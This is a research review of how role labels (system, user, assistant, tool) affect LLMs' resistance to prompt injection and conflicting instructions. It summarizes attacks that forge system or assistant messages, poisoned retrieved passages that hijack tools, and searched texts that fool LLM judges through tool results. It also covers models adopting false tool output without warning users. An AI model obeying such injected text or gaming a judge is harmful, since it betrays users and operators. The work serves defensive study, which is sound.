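Kaya and colleagues conclude that the tool role is the most robust place for retrieved text. Their results clearly support this for OpenAI's models. The tool role was also the best option for Google's models, though attacks still succeeded in almost a quarter of the runs. The claim is not strictly true for Anthropic's models, where the injected passage worked twice in 180 runs as a tool result and never as an assistant message, but two successes are too few to rank the roles. For these models, putting the passage in any separate message was much safer than putting it at the end of the system prompt, where it worked 49 times. All 49 successes came from Sonnet 4, while the other two Anthropic models resisted every time.

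The tool role's low rate fits premise 2, but the rest of the order does not. The passage worked more often as a user message than as a separate system message on OpenAI's models, and the user message was the most dangerous option on Google's. Which of the assistant and user labels was riskier also changed between the two experiments, even on the same five OpenAI models. In the earlier experiment, forged assistant messages worked 27% of the time and user messages 2%. The retrieved passage worked 27% of the time under the user label and 11% under the assistant label.

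The kind of request may explain the change. Models are often trained or explicitly instructed not to reveal a system prompt or leave their assigned job, so they resist a user who demands either. A customer might reasonably ask for a web search, though, and if the passage has the user label and comes last, the model may take it for the customer's latest request. Following it could then be the right response to the label the model received, even though the software applied the wrong one.

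On GPT-4o, an extreme case, the passage without tags around it worked as a user message in 0 of 10 runs with the weak system prompt, 9 of 10 with the hardened one and 10 of 10 with the programming ban. As a tool result, the passage never worked on GPT-4o in 60 runs.

Position complicates the comparison with the system prompt, because a passage at the end of the system prompt comes before the conversation, while the separate messages all come right before the model's reply. The OpenAI results partly isolate the effect of position, since both versions have the system label. Without tags, the passage worked on o4-mini in 29 of 30 runs at the end of the system prompt and in 9 of 30 as a separate system message. On GPT-4.1-mini, it worked in 0 and 20 runs, respectively. Moving the passage within the system role therefore had effects as large as many of the differences between roles, and in opposite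 directions for the two OpenAI models. Position may not be the only cause, because the passage shares a message with the shop's real instructions only when it is in the system prompt.

For this reason, Sonnet 4's drop from 9 successes to 0 or 1 may not be due to the role alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash provides stronger evidence against premise 1 because its assistant, user and tool messages were all in the same place. The passage worked 0 times as an assistant message, 10 times as a user message and 4 times as a tool message.

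Kaya and colleagues suggest that advanced models are more vulnerable to text injected at the end of the system prompt because they follow instructions there better. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 fit this explanation, as do smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never followed the injected text there. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never followed it there either, so model size alone does not explain the pattern.

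The tags had mixed effects too. On OpenAI's models, they cut successes from 43 to 7 of 150 for the separate system message and from 13 to 2 for the tool result, but only from 47 to 33 for the user message. On Google's models, successes rose in two roles, from 21 to 53 of 90 for the assistant message and from 17 to 25 for the tool result. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for the rise in the tool role, going from 10 to 21 of 30. The researchers recommend tags as a standard precaution and suspect that OpenAI trains its models to ignore commands inside them. Their figures for Gemini are a reason to test the tags with the specific model and role first. Gros and Gleave's results are a reason to do similar testing when software presents text to a grading model as a tool result.

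### What hardening protected

Hardening the system prompt reduced task hijacking. On OpenAI's models, average successes under the system label fell from 9.8 with the weak prompt to 6.2 with the hardened one and 2.4 with the programming ban. Under the user label, either stronger prompt reduced task hijacking to zero on all eleven models. Prompts that described the unwanted task more closely worked better, even against text with the system label.

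Stronger prompts did not help against tool hijacking. As the prompt got stronger, the attack's success under the system label rose from 3.0 to 4.0 and then 6.0 on OpenAI's models, and its success under the assistant label rose from 7.3 to 9.0 and then 10.0 on Anthropic's. On GPT-4o, forged system messages hijacked the tool in none of ten runs with the weak prompt and in all ten with each of the stronger ones. Kaya and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's resistance to leaving its job and its resistance to misusing tools are largely independent.

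Hardening can also widen the gap between roles. When the goal was to extract the system prompt from Gemini models, the hardened prompt reduced average successes under the user label from 8.3 to 0, but successes under the assistant label rose from 6.0 to 9.7. A developer who tested the hardened prompt only with user messages would conclude that it had solved the problem.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions to make them harder to attack. The new instructions included general rules, such as ignoring any text that tries to change how the tool works, and specific ones, such as using only the preset channel. When the researchers repeated the experiments, attack success fell by 40–75%. The program committee that accepted the paper noted that it remains unclear how well these defenses would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

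### Why changing one label might defeat a trained defense

Kaya and colleagues attribute their results to distribution shift, meaning that the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Instruction-hierarchy training shows the model refusing user messages that try to override the system message. A flawed plugin lets an attacker put the same text under the system label. This can change as little as one token, but the input no longer resembles the training examples. Tests that use the expected labels therefore overstate the defense's strength in deployment.

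A model that obeys a forged system message is simply applying its hierarchy training to a false label. More of that training could make the attack more effective. The remedy is to prevent untrusted parties from writing under the system label, because the model has no reliable way besides the label to tell a forged system message from a real one.

The argument is more useful for forged assistant messages. If OpenAI's models had learned the ranking as a general rule, they should resist text under the assistant label at least as well as text under the user label. Instead, attacks succeeded 27% of the time under the assistant label and 2% under the user label. This would fit if training had taught the models specifically to distrust user messages that try to change the rules, and had included few or no forged assistant messages. However, the missing message boundary in the user condition could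 have contributed to the difference, and Kaya and colleagues did not train any models to test their explanation. A direct test would be to add forged assistant messages to the training examples and check whether the gap closes.

If the explanation is right, premise 1 is least likely to hold where developers have trained most heavily on one role. That training lowers the success rate of injected text under the label used in the training examples, but may barely change it under the other labels. A very low success rate in user messages could therefore be a sign of narrow training.

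### Tests that include newer models

Kaya and colleagues' eleven models are all from mid-2025 or earlier. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, from May 2026, includes newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash and compares more closely matched conditions. Each of its 13 models had an attacker-controlled tool, and identical adversarial text appeared either in the tool's output or in its description. The user's task, the available tools and the test for success stayed the same.

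Averaged over all models, the attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time in outputs and 31.5% in descriptions. The difference was much larger for some individual models, and its direction varied. Gemini-3-Flash followed 8.8% of the attacks in outputs and 74.6% in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions. GPT-5.4 followed none of 403 attacks in outputs, but between 18% and 41% of those in descriptions, depending on which of four sets of tasks was used.

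Moving the text from outputs to descriptions also changed the ranking of the models, with 35 of the 78 possible pairs switching order. A statistical model that lets each language model react differently to the two locations fits the 6,830 attempts far better than one that assumes the same shift for all. The models differed more in which malicious tasks they would carry out than in which location they were vulnerable to.

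The study moves text between two parts of the tool interface, so it can't show whether new models still treat forged system or assistant messages as the older ones did. It also uses mainly one family of adversarial text. Syed and Yasaei's corrected comparison is closer to a test of changing roles, but it covers only user messages and text attached to tools. Neither study repeats the comparison across all the labels on 2026 models.

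Kaya and colleagues' experiment and the 2026 study both tested a model called GPT-4.1. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the passage about a competing brand never worked on it as a tool result in 60 runs. In the 2026 study, attacks in tool outputs worked more than half the time. The two studies used different adversarial text and different tasks, so a low success rate for one attack under a label may not carry over to other attacks under the same label.

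A model's weaker location tended to stay the same across kinds of task. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* used three sets of tasks to predict the weaker location in the fourth, and the predictions were right 76.9% of the time (95% interval 59.6% to 92.3%). A developer who has tested a model in both locations can therefore reasonably guess where to look first in a new application. The pattern did not carry over to models from a different provider, so a developer who changes provider needs to test both locations again.

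## Whether the system message outweighs the user message

Wallace and colleagues' ranking and OpenAI's Model Spec both place the system message above the user message, so premise 2 should be easiest to confirm on this pair. Attacks are a poor test of it because a model may refuse a harmful request whatever role it comes in. Researchers therefore often use harmless conflicts, where refusal training gives the model no reason to prefer either instruction. For example, the system message might ask for English and the user message for French, and the researcher records which language the model uses.

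### Six pairs of incompatible instructions

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible instructions. The pairs covered language, capitalization, word count, sentence count, whether to include certain keywords, and how often to use the word "like". The system message contained one instruction, and the user message contained the task and the opposing instruction. They ran each combination of task and pair twice, swapping the two instructions the second time, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Programs checked which instruction each reply satisfied.

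The table gives the share of replies that satisfied only the system instruction, except in the first column, where there was just one instruction. The last column comes from an additional experiment in the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, in which the researchers numbered the two instructions and added a sentence to the user message stating which number took priority.

| Model | One instruction, no conflict | Conflict, role label alone | System message insists | Written priority rule |
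|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

All six models could follow the instructions and could follow a written priority rule at least half the time, but they mostly did not infer that priority from the role labels. For every model, the rule worked at least as well in the user message as in the system message. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% in the user message and 37.2% in the system message.

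Geng and colleagues define a priority adherence ratio, R1/(R1 + R2), where R1 is the share of replies that satisfy only the system instruction and R2 the share that satisfy only the user's. A model that ignored roles would score 50%, because each pair of instructions is also run with the roles swapped, which cancels out any preference for English or for short answers. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6% and Qwen2.5-7B 14.4%. When Qwen followed exactly one of the two instructions, it followed the user's about six times out of seven. This large inversion may not be due to the role label, since the user's instruction also came later in the stream.

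In many cases, the models' own preferences outweighed the effect of the role. Geng and colleagues measured these preferences by putting two conflicting instructions in the user message and calculating (Ra − Rb)/(Ra + Rb), where Ra and Rb are the rates at which the model follows each one. A value of 0.5 means that the model follows one instruction three times as often as the other, and many values were higher. Every model preferred lowercase to capitals, for example.

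Models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of replies. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of replies. In those cases it almost never obeyed the user (0.7%), but about half the time it satisfied neither instruction. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the user in half of the cases where it mentioned the conflict. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's hierarchy training.

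### Job titles and majorities

Ordinary wording can also signal authority without a role label. Geng and colleagues tested this by putting both instructions in one user message and attributing them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. They varied the order of the instructions and which one came from the stronger source, so 50% again means the cue had no effect.

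| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that such cues influence models more than role labels do. GPT-4o mini fits that conclusion well, since the role arrangement barely changed its results and all three cues changed them by 20 points or more. Claude and Qwen fit it less well. Claude's scores for the CEO and *Nature* are higher than its score for the system message, but they are below 50%, so it followed the intern and the blog more often. On Qwen, the CEO's title shifted the result by only 4 points from neutral, while splitting the instructions between system and user messages shifted it by 36 points in the user's favor. Only the claim of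 majority support clearly worked on all three models.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested the same kind of conflicts on Llama models. With short prompts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's instruction in 42% of replies and a system instruction in 7%. A model that ignored job titles would also follow the CEO nearly half the time, so the 42% is weak evidence that the title had an effect. The evidence is better for longer, more detailed prompts, where the instruction backed by the majority was followed 60% of the time.

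Neither study tested a cue directly against a role, for example by putting an intern's instruction in the system message and a CEO's conflicting instruction in the user message. That comparison would matter for security because an attacker who can't forge a role label can still claim a job title.

### Three groups of models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues accounted for the models' preferences by subtracting a same-role control, which gives the System Authority Delta described earlier. When there was no conflict, the models nearly always followed the instruction in either role, so premise 1 nearly holds for harmless, uncontradicted instructions. When instructions conflicted, models followed the system message at rates ranging from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96.

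The deltas divide the models into three groups:

| Group | Models and System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Respect the hierarchy | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
| Barely react to the role | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| Go against the hierarchy | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

Within the Gemma 4 family, the delta grows with model size. But size alone is not enough for a large delta, since Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, has one of the lowest values.

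The study also phrased each instruction in five ways per role, from plain to pleading or commanding. When the user message told the model to disregard earlier instructions, the two Llama models followed the system message 2% of the time or less. The three models that follow the hierarchy had no comparable drop. The pattern reversed for phrasing in the system message, where claiming absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points over plain wording but left Llama-3.1-8B's almost unchanged.

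### Message boundaries, labels and the role itself

The same-role control puts both instructions in one message, while the conflict condition splits them across two. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured the effect of that split alone. They built 1,080 scenarios in which two instructions conflict over a format, a tool to call, a file to write, the order of some steps or whether to refuse a harmless action. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million scored replies.

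When two conflicting instructions shared a message, 72–95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. Putting them in two separate user messages lowered that share by 20–61 points, even though the role stayed the same. This drop is large enough to account for the negative deltas of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, which may come from the message boundary rather than the system role. Gemma-3-27B's template has no boundary between system and user text, and its delta was near zero, as expected if the boundary is the cause. For gpt-oss-20b, which was in both studies, the split alone lowered the first instruction's share by 23 points, so the system role probably adds more than the +0.20 that Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured.

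Laddha and colleagues also placed the operator's instruction either in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or in a user message under the same written heading. When the operator's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it in 88% of decided conflicts if it was in the developer message and in 54–63% if it was in a user message. The position and wording were the same, so this is good evidence that the role label itself affects which instruction gpt-oss follows.

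When the system message came first, as it usually does, model families differed widely in how often they followed it over a later, conflicting instruction. Qwen 3 models did so 6–17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12–42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-120b reached 76% and the similarly large Qwen3.5-122B only 35–37%. A likely cause is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the roles, but its chat template differs too. The gpt-oss figures exclude replies in which the model took no action. With those replies included, the two models followed the system message 35% and 51% of the time.

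Whether putting the operator's instruction in the real system message helps or hurts can depend on the task. When the instructions concerned which tool to call or which file to write, models followed the operator's instruction over the conflicting one less often when it was in the real system message than when it was under a heading in a user message. The drop was 6–49 points and appeared on all 26 configurations. For formatting instructions, no configuration showed such a drop, and the real system message helped by 11–14 points on gpt-oss. Chat templates write the descriptions of available tools into the system or developer message, so models may overlook the operator's instruction beside them. The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from an effect of the role.

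Moving the operator's instruction to the end of the conversation raised its share of wins by 20–48 points on Qwen 3, which accepts late system messages. A model like this mostly follows the latest message. For such models, premise 2 gives the wrong worst case, because a test that puts an instruction in an early system message will underestimate how often the model would obey the same instruction from a user.

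### Reading and changing the outcome inside the model

When the system and user messages conflict, a model that obeys the user may have an internal record of which message it will follow, and researchers could find and alter that record. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at the prompt's last token whether the reply would follow the system or the user message.

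The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.50. Some conflicts nearly always end the same way, which makes a good score easier to reach. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were phrased and which one was in the system message reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 points.

Probes also reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, but these best scores came from tokens in the model's partial or complete reply. The researchers found no general signal for "the system wins". When they trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss, about what guessing would give.

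To test whether such a signal affects the reply, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it generated text. They trained one probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Steering along the average raised the rate at which coherent replies followed the system message from 0.132 to 0.530. Six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction rose above 0.65, and the other two stayed near zero. The direction that best separated the outcomes was almost useless for steering, reaching only 0.156, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction controls the behavior.

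The researchers tested steering on only one model and four of the 41 conflicts, and their scoring was sometimes lenient. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the steered model wrote in the future tense, but the automatic check accepted the response because it only ruled out the past tense.

Zeng and colleagues achieved larger changes with a different method. For each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, they calculated how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the reply. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more, they amplified the stored values for the system instruction and weakened those for the user's. This raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate rose from 4.9% to 92.0% in a version where both messages repeated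 the task.

The method requires knowing beforehand which text the model should follow, and it works just as well in reverse. Zeng and colleagues used it to reduce how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's instruction from 42% to 15%. The models can evidently carry out the system instruction when something leads them to favor it, but the role label often fails to do so.

### Newer models

*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) tested more recent models with questions about images. The system message set a rule, such as listing the coordinates of objects before answering, and in half of the 4,516 cases the user explicitly told the model to ignore it. GPT-5.4 followed the rule in 83.5% of cases without a conflict and 83.3% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 79.4% and 75.0%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 52.5% to 30.4%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 60.9% to 8.4%, lower than the rates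 of the smaller models in its family. Better instruction following therefore does not by itself make a model give the system message priority over the user message.

Aggressive wording explains little of these drops. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a blunt command to ignore the system message's rule lowered compliance from 55.1% to 17.3%, and a polite personal request that contradicted the rule still lowered it to 25.5%.

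The leading commercial models thus no longer show the failures reported in *Control Illusion*, but many open-weight models still do. McCauley and colleagues' scores on system-user conflicts show the same split. However, Yeo and Kim did not run a control with the rule and the request to drop it in the same role. GPT-5.4 may therefore keep to the system rule because it is in the system message, or because the model resists requests to drop a rule regardless of role.

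### From output languages to attacks

A test with conflicting but harmless instructions can show whether a model uses the role label to choose between instructions it would otherwise follow. The test is much weaker evidence of how the model handles adversarial text, where the results can differ in either direction.

When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini harmless system and user messages that conflicted, it followed the user slightly more often than the system message. It was also one of the five OpenAI models on which Kaya and colleagues' user-message attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. The model had apparently learned to resist users who demand the system prompt or a different task, without learning that system messages outrank user messages in general. A model that often follows the user in harmless conflicts therefore won't necessarily give in to attacks from users.

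A high score is also weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. A jailbreak need not contradict the system message, so a model could obey an instruction to answer in English every time a user asks for French and still help with a crime. Attackers choose their wording, and the Llama models' collapse shows that the worst case can be far from the average over ordinary phrasings. Even among harmless tasks, the effect of the role reversed between formatting and tool calls, and prompt injections do much of their damage through tool calls.

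The most recent results come from attacks on models. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which earns rewards for making models violate higher-priority instructions, and trains new models against the attacks it finds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one kind of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions.

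Astra's result is strong evidence that such attacks now rarely work in user messages. It doesn't show that the role label is the reason, because the published evaluation has no condition that puts the same text in a message with the authority to change the rules. Without such a condition, Wang and colleagues' tuned GPT-3.5 model would also have seemed to respect roles.

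## When a tool result is believed more than a user message

Premise 2 predicts that adversarial text will succeed no more often in a tool result than in a user message, but it covers only authority, not credibility. Suppose the kettle shop's stock program returns "14 left" while a customer insists the kettle has sold out. The model should believe the program, even though the customer has more authority. An attacker who can write into a tool result may benefit from the same trust.

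Gros and Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, came across this problem while testing a simple defense. Companies often use a language model as a judge, for instance to grade another model's answers or filter spam. The judge has to read text whose author may want a particular verdict, and developers usually paste that text into the user message. Gros and Gleave tested whether putting it in a tool result instead would protect the judge.

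### Five layouts for an untrusted answer

In the main task, the judge reads a grade-school math problem, the reference answer and a candidate's answer, then marks the candidate's answer correct or incorrect. The attacker submits a text that contains no solution and succeeds if the judge marks it correct. In a second task, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counts as a success. In a third, the judge compares two answers, and the attacker has to beat a real answer from OpenAI's o3-mini without knowing which position its own text will take.

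The simplest layout puts everything in one user message. The second moves the grading instructions to the system message and leaves the problem and the candidate's answer in the user message. The third, the tool layout, also keeps the instructions in the system message but puts the candidate's answer in a mock tool result. The builder writes both the assistant's call to fetch the answer and the tool's output, without running any program. The last two layouts are the second and third with an added warning that the answer is untrusted and may contain an attempt to manipulate the verdict. The warning is in the system message and, when the answer is in a tool result, also in the tool's description.

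Gros and Gleave then used a second language model to search for a text that would fool each judge. In each of seven rounds, this attacking model proposed a text, they tried it on 20 items, and the model received the success rate and a few of the judge's replies to guide its next revision. They ran 18 searches for each combination of judge, task and layout, six with each of three attacking models. They then measured the success rate of the best text from each search on 60 new items.

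### Grading mathematics

These are the average success rates on the math task:

| Judge | All in user message | Instructions in system, answer in user | Answer in tool result | Answer in user, with warning | Answer in tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
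| Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Without warnings, every judge was easiest to fool when the answer was in a tool result. The rate at which GPT-5.4 was fooled rose from 0.28 with everything in the user message to 0.60, and Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The grading instructions also moved into the system message in those two comparisons, so the increases overstate the effect of the tool role itself. When the instructions stayed in the system message, moving the answer into a tool result raised Haiku's rate by 34 points and GPT-5.4's by 17. GPT-5.4's increase could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2 to 38 points. The other six judges all showed a clear increase.

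The evidence on GPT-5.4 is much stronger once the warning is in place. The warning cut attack success from 0.43 to 0.02 when the answer was in the user message, but did not reduce it when the answer was in a tool result (0.60 without the warning, 0.63 with it). These are averages over searches whose results varied widely. With the warning, a quarter of the searches found a text that worked at least 86% of the time when the answer was in a tool result, while at least three quarters found essentially nothing when it was in the user message. A builder who tested the warning with answers in user messages, then moved the answers into tool results as an extra precaution, would have raised attack success against the judge about thirtyfold.

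In the tool layout, however, adding the warning lowered the attack success rate from 0.91 to 0.28 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Gemma, so some models do apply a warning to tool results. Across all tasks and models, the warning clearly lowered attack success in 7 of 42 comparisons and raised it in 3.

Gros and Gleave made three comparisons between tool and non-tool layouts for each judge and task, and kept 60 after excluding three with formatting problems. Tool wrapping raised attack success in 29 comparisons and lowered it in one, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The effect was unclear in the other 30. If layout made no difference, about three of the 60 intervals would exclude zero by chance, split between increases and decreases. Of the 29 increases, 17 were on the math task, and 9 were for Qwen3-8B, the weakest judge, which showed an increase in every comparison. The one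 decrease was for Gemma on the math task, in the comparison between the two layouts with warnings.

### Ratings, comparisons and a misleading parser

On the rating task, only 5 of 18 comparisons showed a clear increase, but the scoring method hid part of the effect. The judge writes a comment and a rating in brackets, and the standard parser, a short program that extracts the rating, takes the first bracketed number it finds. If the attacker's text contains a perfect score and the judge quotes it while explaining why the answer is worthless, the parser records the quoted score as the judge's rating.

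Gros and Gleave repeated the attack searches with a parser that takes the last number instead. With everything in the user message, Sonnet 4.6's success rate was 0.81 under the first parser and 0.01 under the second. In the tool layout, it was 0.82 and 0.21. False successes under the first parser were so common in every layout that they hid a real difference of 20 points. With the better parser, 11 of the 18 comparisons showed a clear increase and none showed a clear decrease. Substituting these 18 results into the overall count would give 35 increases out of 60.

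A parser can also produce a difference in the other direction. Tool wrapping seemed to cut Haiku 4.5's rate from 0.91 to 0.61, but Haiku often wrote its ratings in a format the parser couldn't read. Even on harmless answers, the parser could read between 32% and 72% of the ratings, depending on the layout, so Gros and Gleave left Haiku's ratings out of the count.

Judges that compared two answers were the hardest to fool. Outside the tool layouts, attack success rates were mostly below 0.1, probably because a text that names one slot as the winner can be right only half the time. GPT-5.4's rate still rose from 0.00 with everything in the user message to 0.08 in the tool layout, and the gap was 13 points when the attacker always knew its slot. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in that variant. Qwen3-8B had the largest increase, from 0.14 to 0.53 when only the answer moved to the tool result,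 but part of that increase arose because tool wrapping made the model a worse judge even without an attack. When both answers were honest, it chose the weaker one 16% of the time in the user layout and 33% in the tool layout.

### Why the order might invert

Most of the texts that worked on the math task repeated the verdict the attacker wanted, then either claimed that an earlier check had confirmed the answer or posed as an authority entitled to dictate the verdict. Gros and Gleave suggest that such a claim is more convincing in a tool result because tools are usually right in a model's training data. The output of a Python script, for example, tends to be more reliable than what a user says or what the model remembers. Placing text in the tool role would then signal to the model both that the text has no right to give orders and that it is probably true.

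They offer this as speculation, and their experiment can't rule out other causes. Position could contribute, because in their simplified example of the tool layout the untrusted answer is the last thing the judge reads, while in the user layout a line about the required output follows it. The mock tool call may also look unlike anything the model saw in training, and they suggest imitating a real coding agent's file-reading tools might work better.

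The attacks were also static, so one text had to work on every question. An attacker who instead adds a persuasive ending to a weak but genuine answer might find a different layout easiest to exploit. The searches were short, so a more skilled attacker could succeed more often in every layout, and perhaps equally often in all of them.

Most of the judges ran at default settings without extended reasoning, and turning it on makes a large difference for at least one of them. When Gros and Gleave replayed the same texts against GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning set to medium, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.27 in the tool layout and from 0.75 to 0.25 with the answer in the user message, so the gap between the roles shrank from 22 points to 2. With warnings, the tool layout was slightly safer than the user message, at 0.08 against 0.11. Nobody had tuned those texts against a reasoning judge, however,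 and a new search might find better ones. Reasoning also doesn't always close the gap, since the Qwen models reasoned by default and the success rate against Qwen3.5-flash still rose from 0.52 to 0.80 when the answer moved into a tool result.

### False facts that contain no instruction

Some of the grading attacks contained orders as well as claims, so their results don't separate the effect of believing a claim from that of obeying an order. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used no orders and gave 14 models a working tool, changing only the facts in its output. For web searches, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. For a program that runs code, they changed the numbers it printed. For a second model that summarizes documents, they replaced a main claim with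 a false one.

The models put the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summary runs and 35.5% of code runs. Some of this is reasonable, since the point of a search is to learn something new. But on questions that a model had answered correctly without a tool, the rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. More capable models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each still adopted about half of the false search results. When these models had a correct answer, the false result replaced it in 33–40% of cases.

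For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also presented the same false content in two other ways, as information from the user and under a heading for background context. These are the shares of runs in which the models adopted it:

| Source of the false content | Tool result | User's information | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
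| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For searches and summaries, the models believed the user about as readily as the tool, which premise 1 would predict. For code output, they almost never accepted a wrong number from the user but accepted it from the tool 40% of the time. The difference may depend on whether the model can check the content. A model can redo a sum, and seems to do so when a user supplies the result, but it can't check from memory who this year's chancellor is. The role label may not be the only cause, since the model had a tool to call only in the tool condition, where the number was the output of a calculation it had requested.

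The models' reasoning suggests that they often accepted the tool's result despite detecting a conflict. In the code runs where two Qwen models reported the tool's wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and stated the correct value 64–73% of the time. Across search and code runs, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user.

Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of false code output from 40.2% to 30.4% without reducing accuracy when the tool was right. Labeling search results as low-reliability lowered their adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Both effects are modest, as was the warning's effect on most judges in the tool layout.

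*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a single model, Claude Opus 5, on an artificial task. The model had to report the color code assigned to an item, or abstain if it had no basis for an answer. It reported a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in 0 of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. A repetition four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. The model again reported the false code more often when it came from a tool result, but that rate had halved, so the exact figures are unreliable.

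A third experiment weakens the apparent evidence from the first two that a tool result has special credibility. Bronder had the user say that two records would follow, one in a tool result and one as plain text in the same user turn, and ask the model to inspect both. The model reported the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. The user's introduction was enough to make ordinary text as convincing as a tool result. In the earlier experiments, the user had asked the model to retrieve a record, and only the tool result answered that request, which may be why the assistant message had no effect. The model also had no evidence that the code was false, so reporting it was arguably correct.

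Bronder also tried wrapping the tool's record in extra fields, including one that marked it as unchecked. The model reported false codes about as often as before (15 of 24), but its use of correct codes fell from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12. The numbers are small and ten fields changed at once, so the unchecked label may not have caused the drop. If it did, it would be worse than no label, because it made the model doubt true records without making it doubt false ones.

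### Commands and claims

These results seem to conflict with Kaya and colleagues' finding that the tool role was the safest place for retrieved text on OpenAI's and Google's models, but the attacks were of different kinds. Kaya and colleagues' poisoned passage contained a command to carry out a search, so it needed authority, which a tool result lacks. The grading attacks mostly depended on the judge believing something. An earlier experiment by SecAlign's developers, cited by Gros and Gleave, fits this explanation. When they put simple commands to ignore the instructions into a mock tool result, GPT-4o-mini followed them 1% of the time. SecAlign is a defense against prompt injection.

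The tasks differ as well. A chatbot can ignore a command in a product comment and still answer the customer's question, but a judge has to treat the tool result as relevant because it contains the answer being graded. The grading attacks also came from a search against each layout, while Kaya and colleagues chose their text beforehand. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

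No experiment has yet tested both commands and false claims in both user messages and tool results on the same models. If the explanation is right, a command should have less effect in a tool result than in a user message, and a false claim should have at least as much. Yang and colleagues' code results fit the second prediction, but their search results fit only its weaker form, in which a false claim has the same effect in either role.

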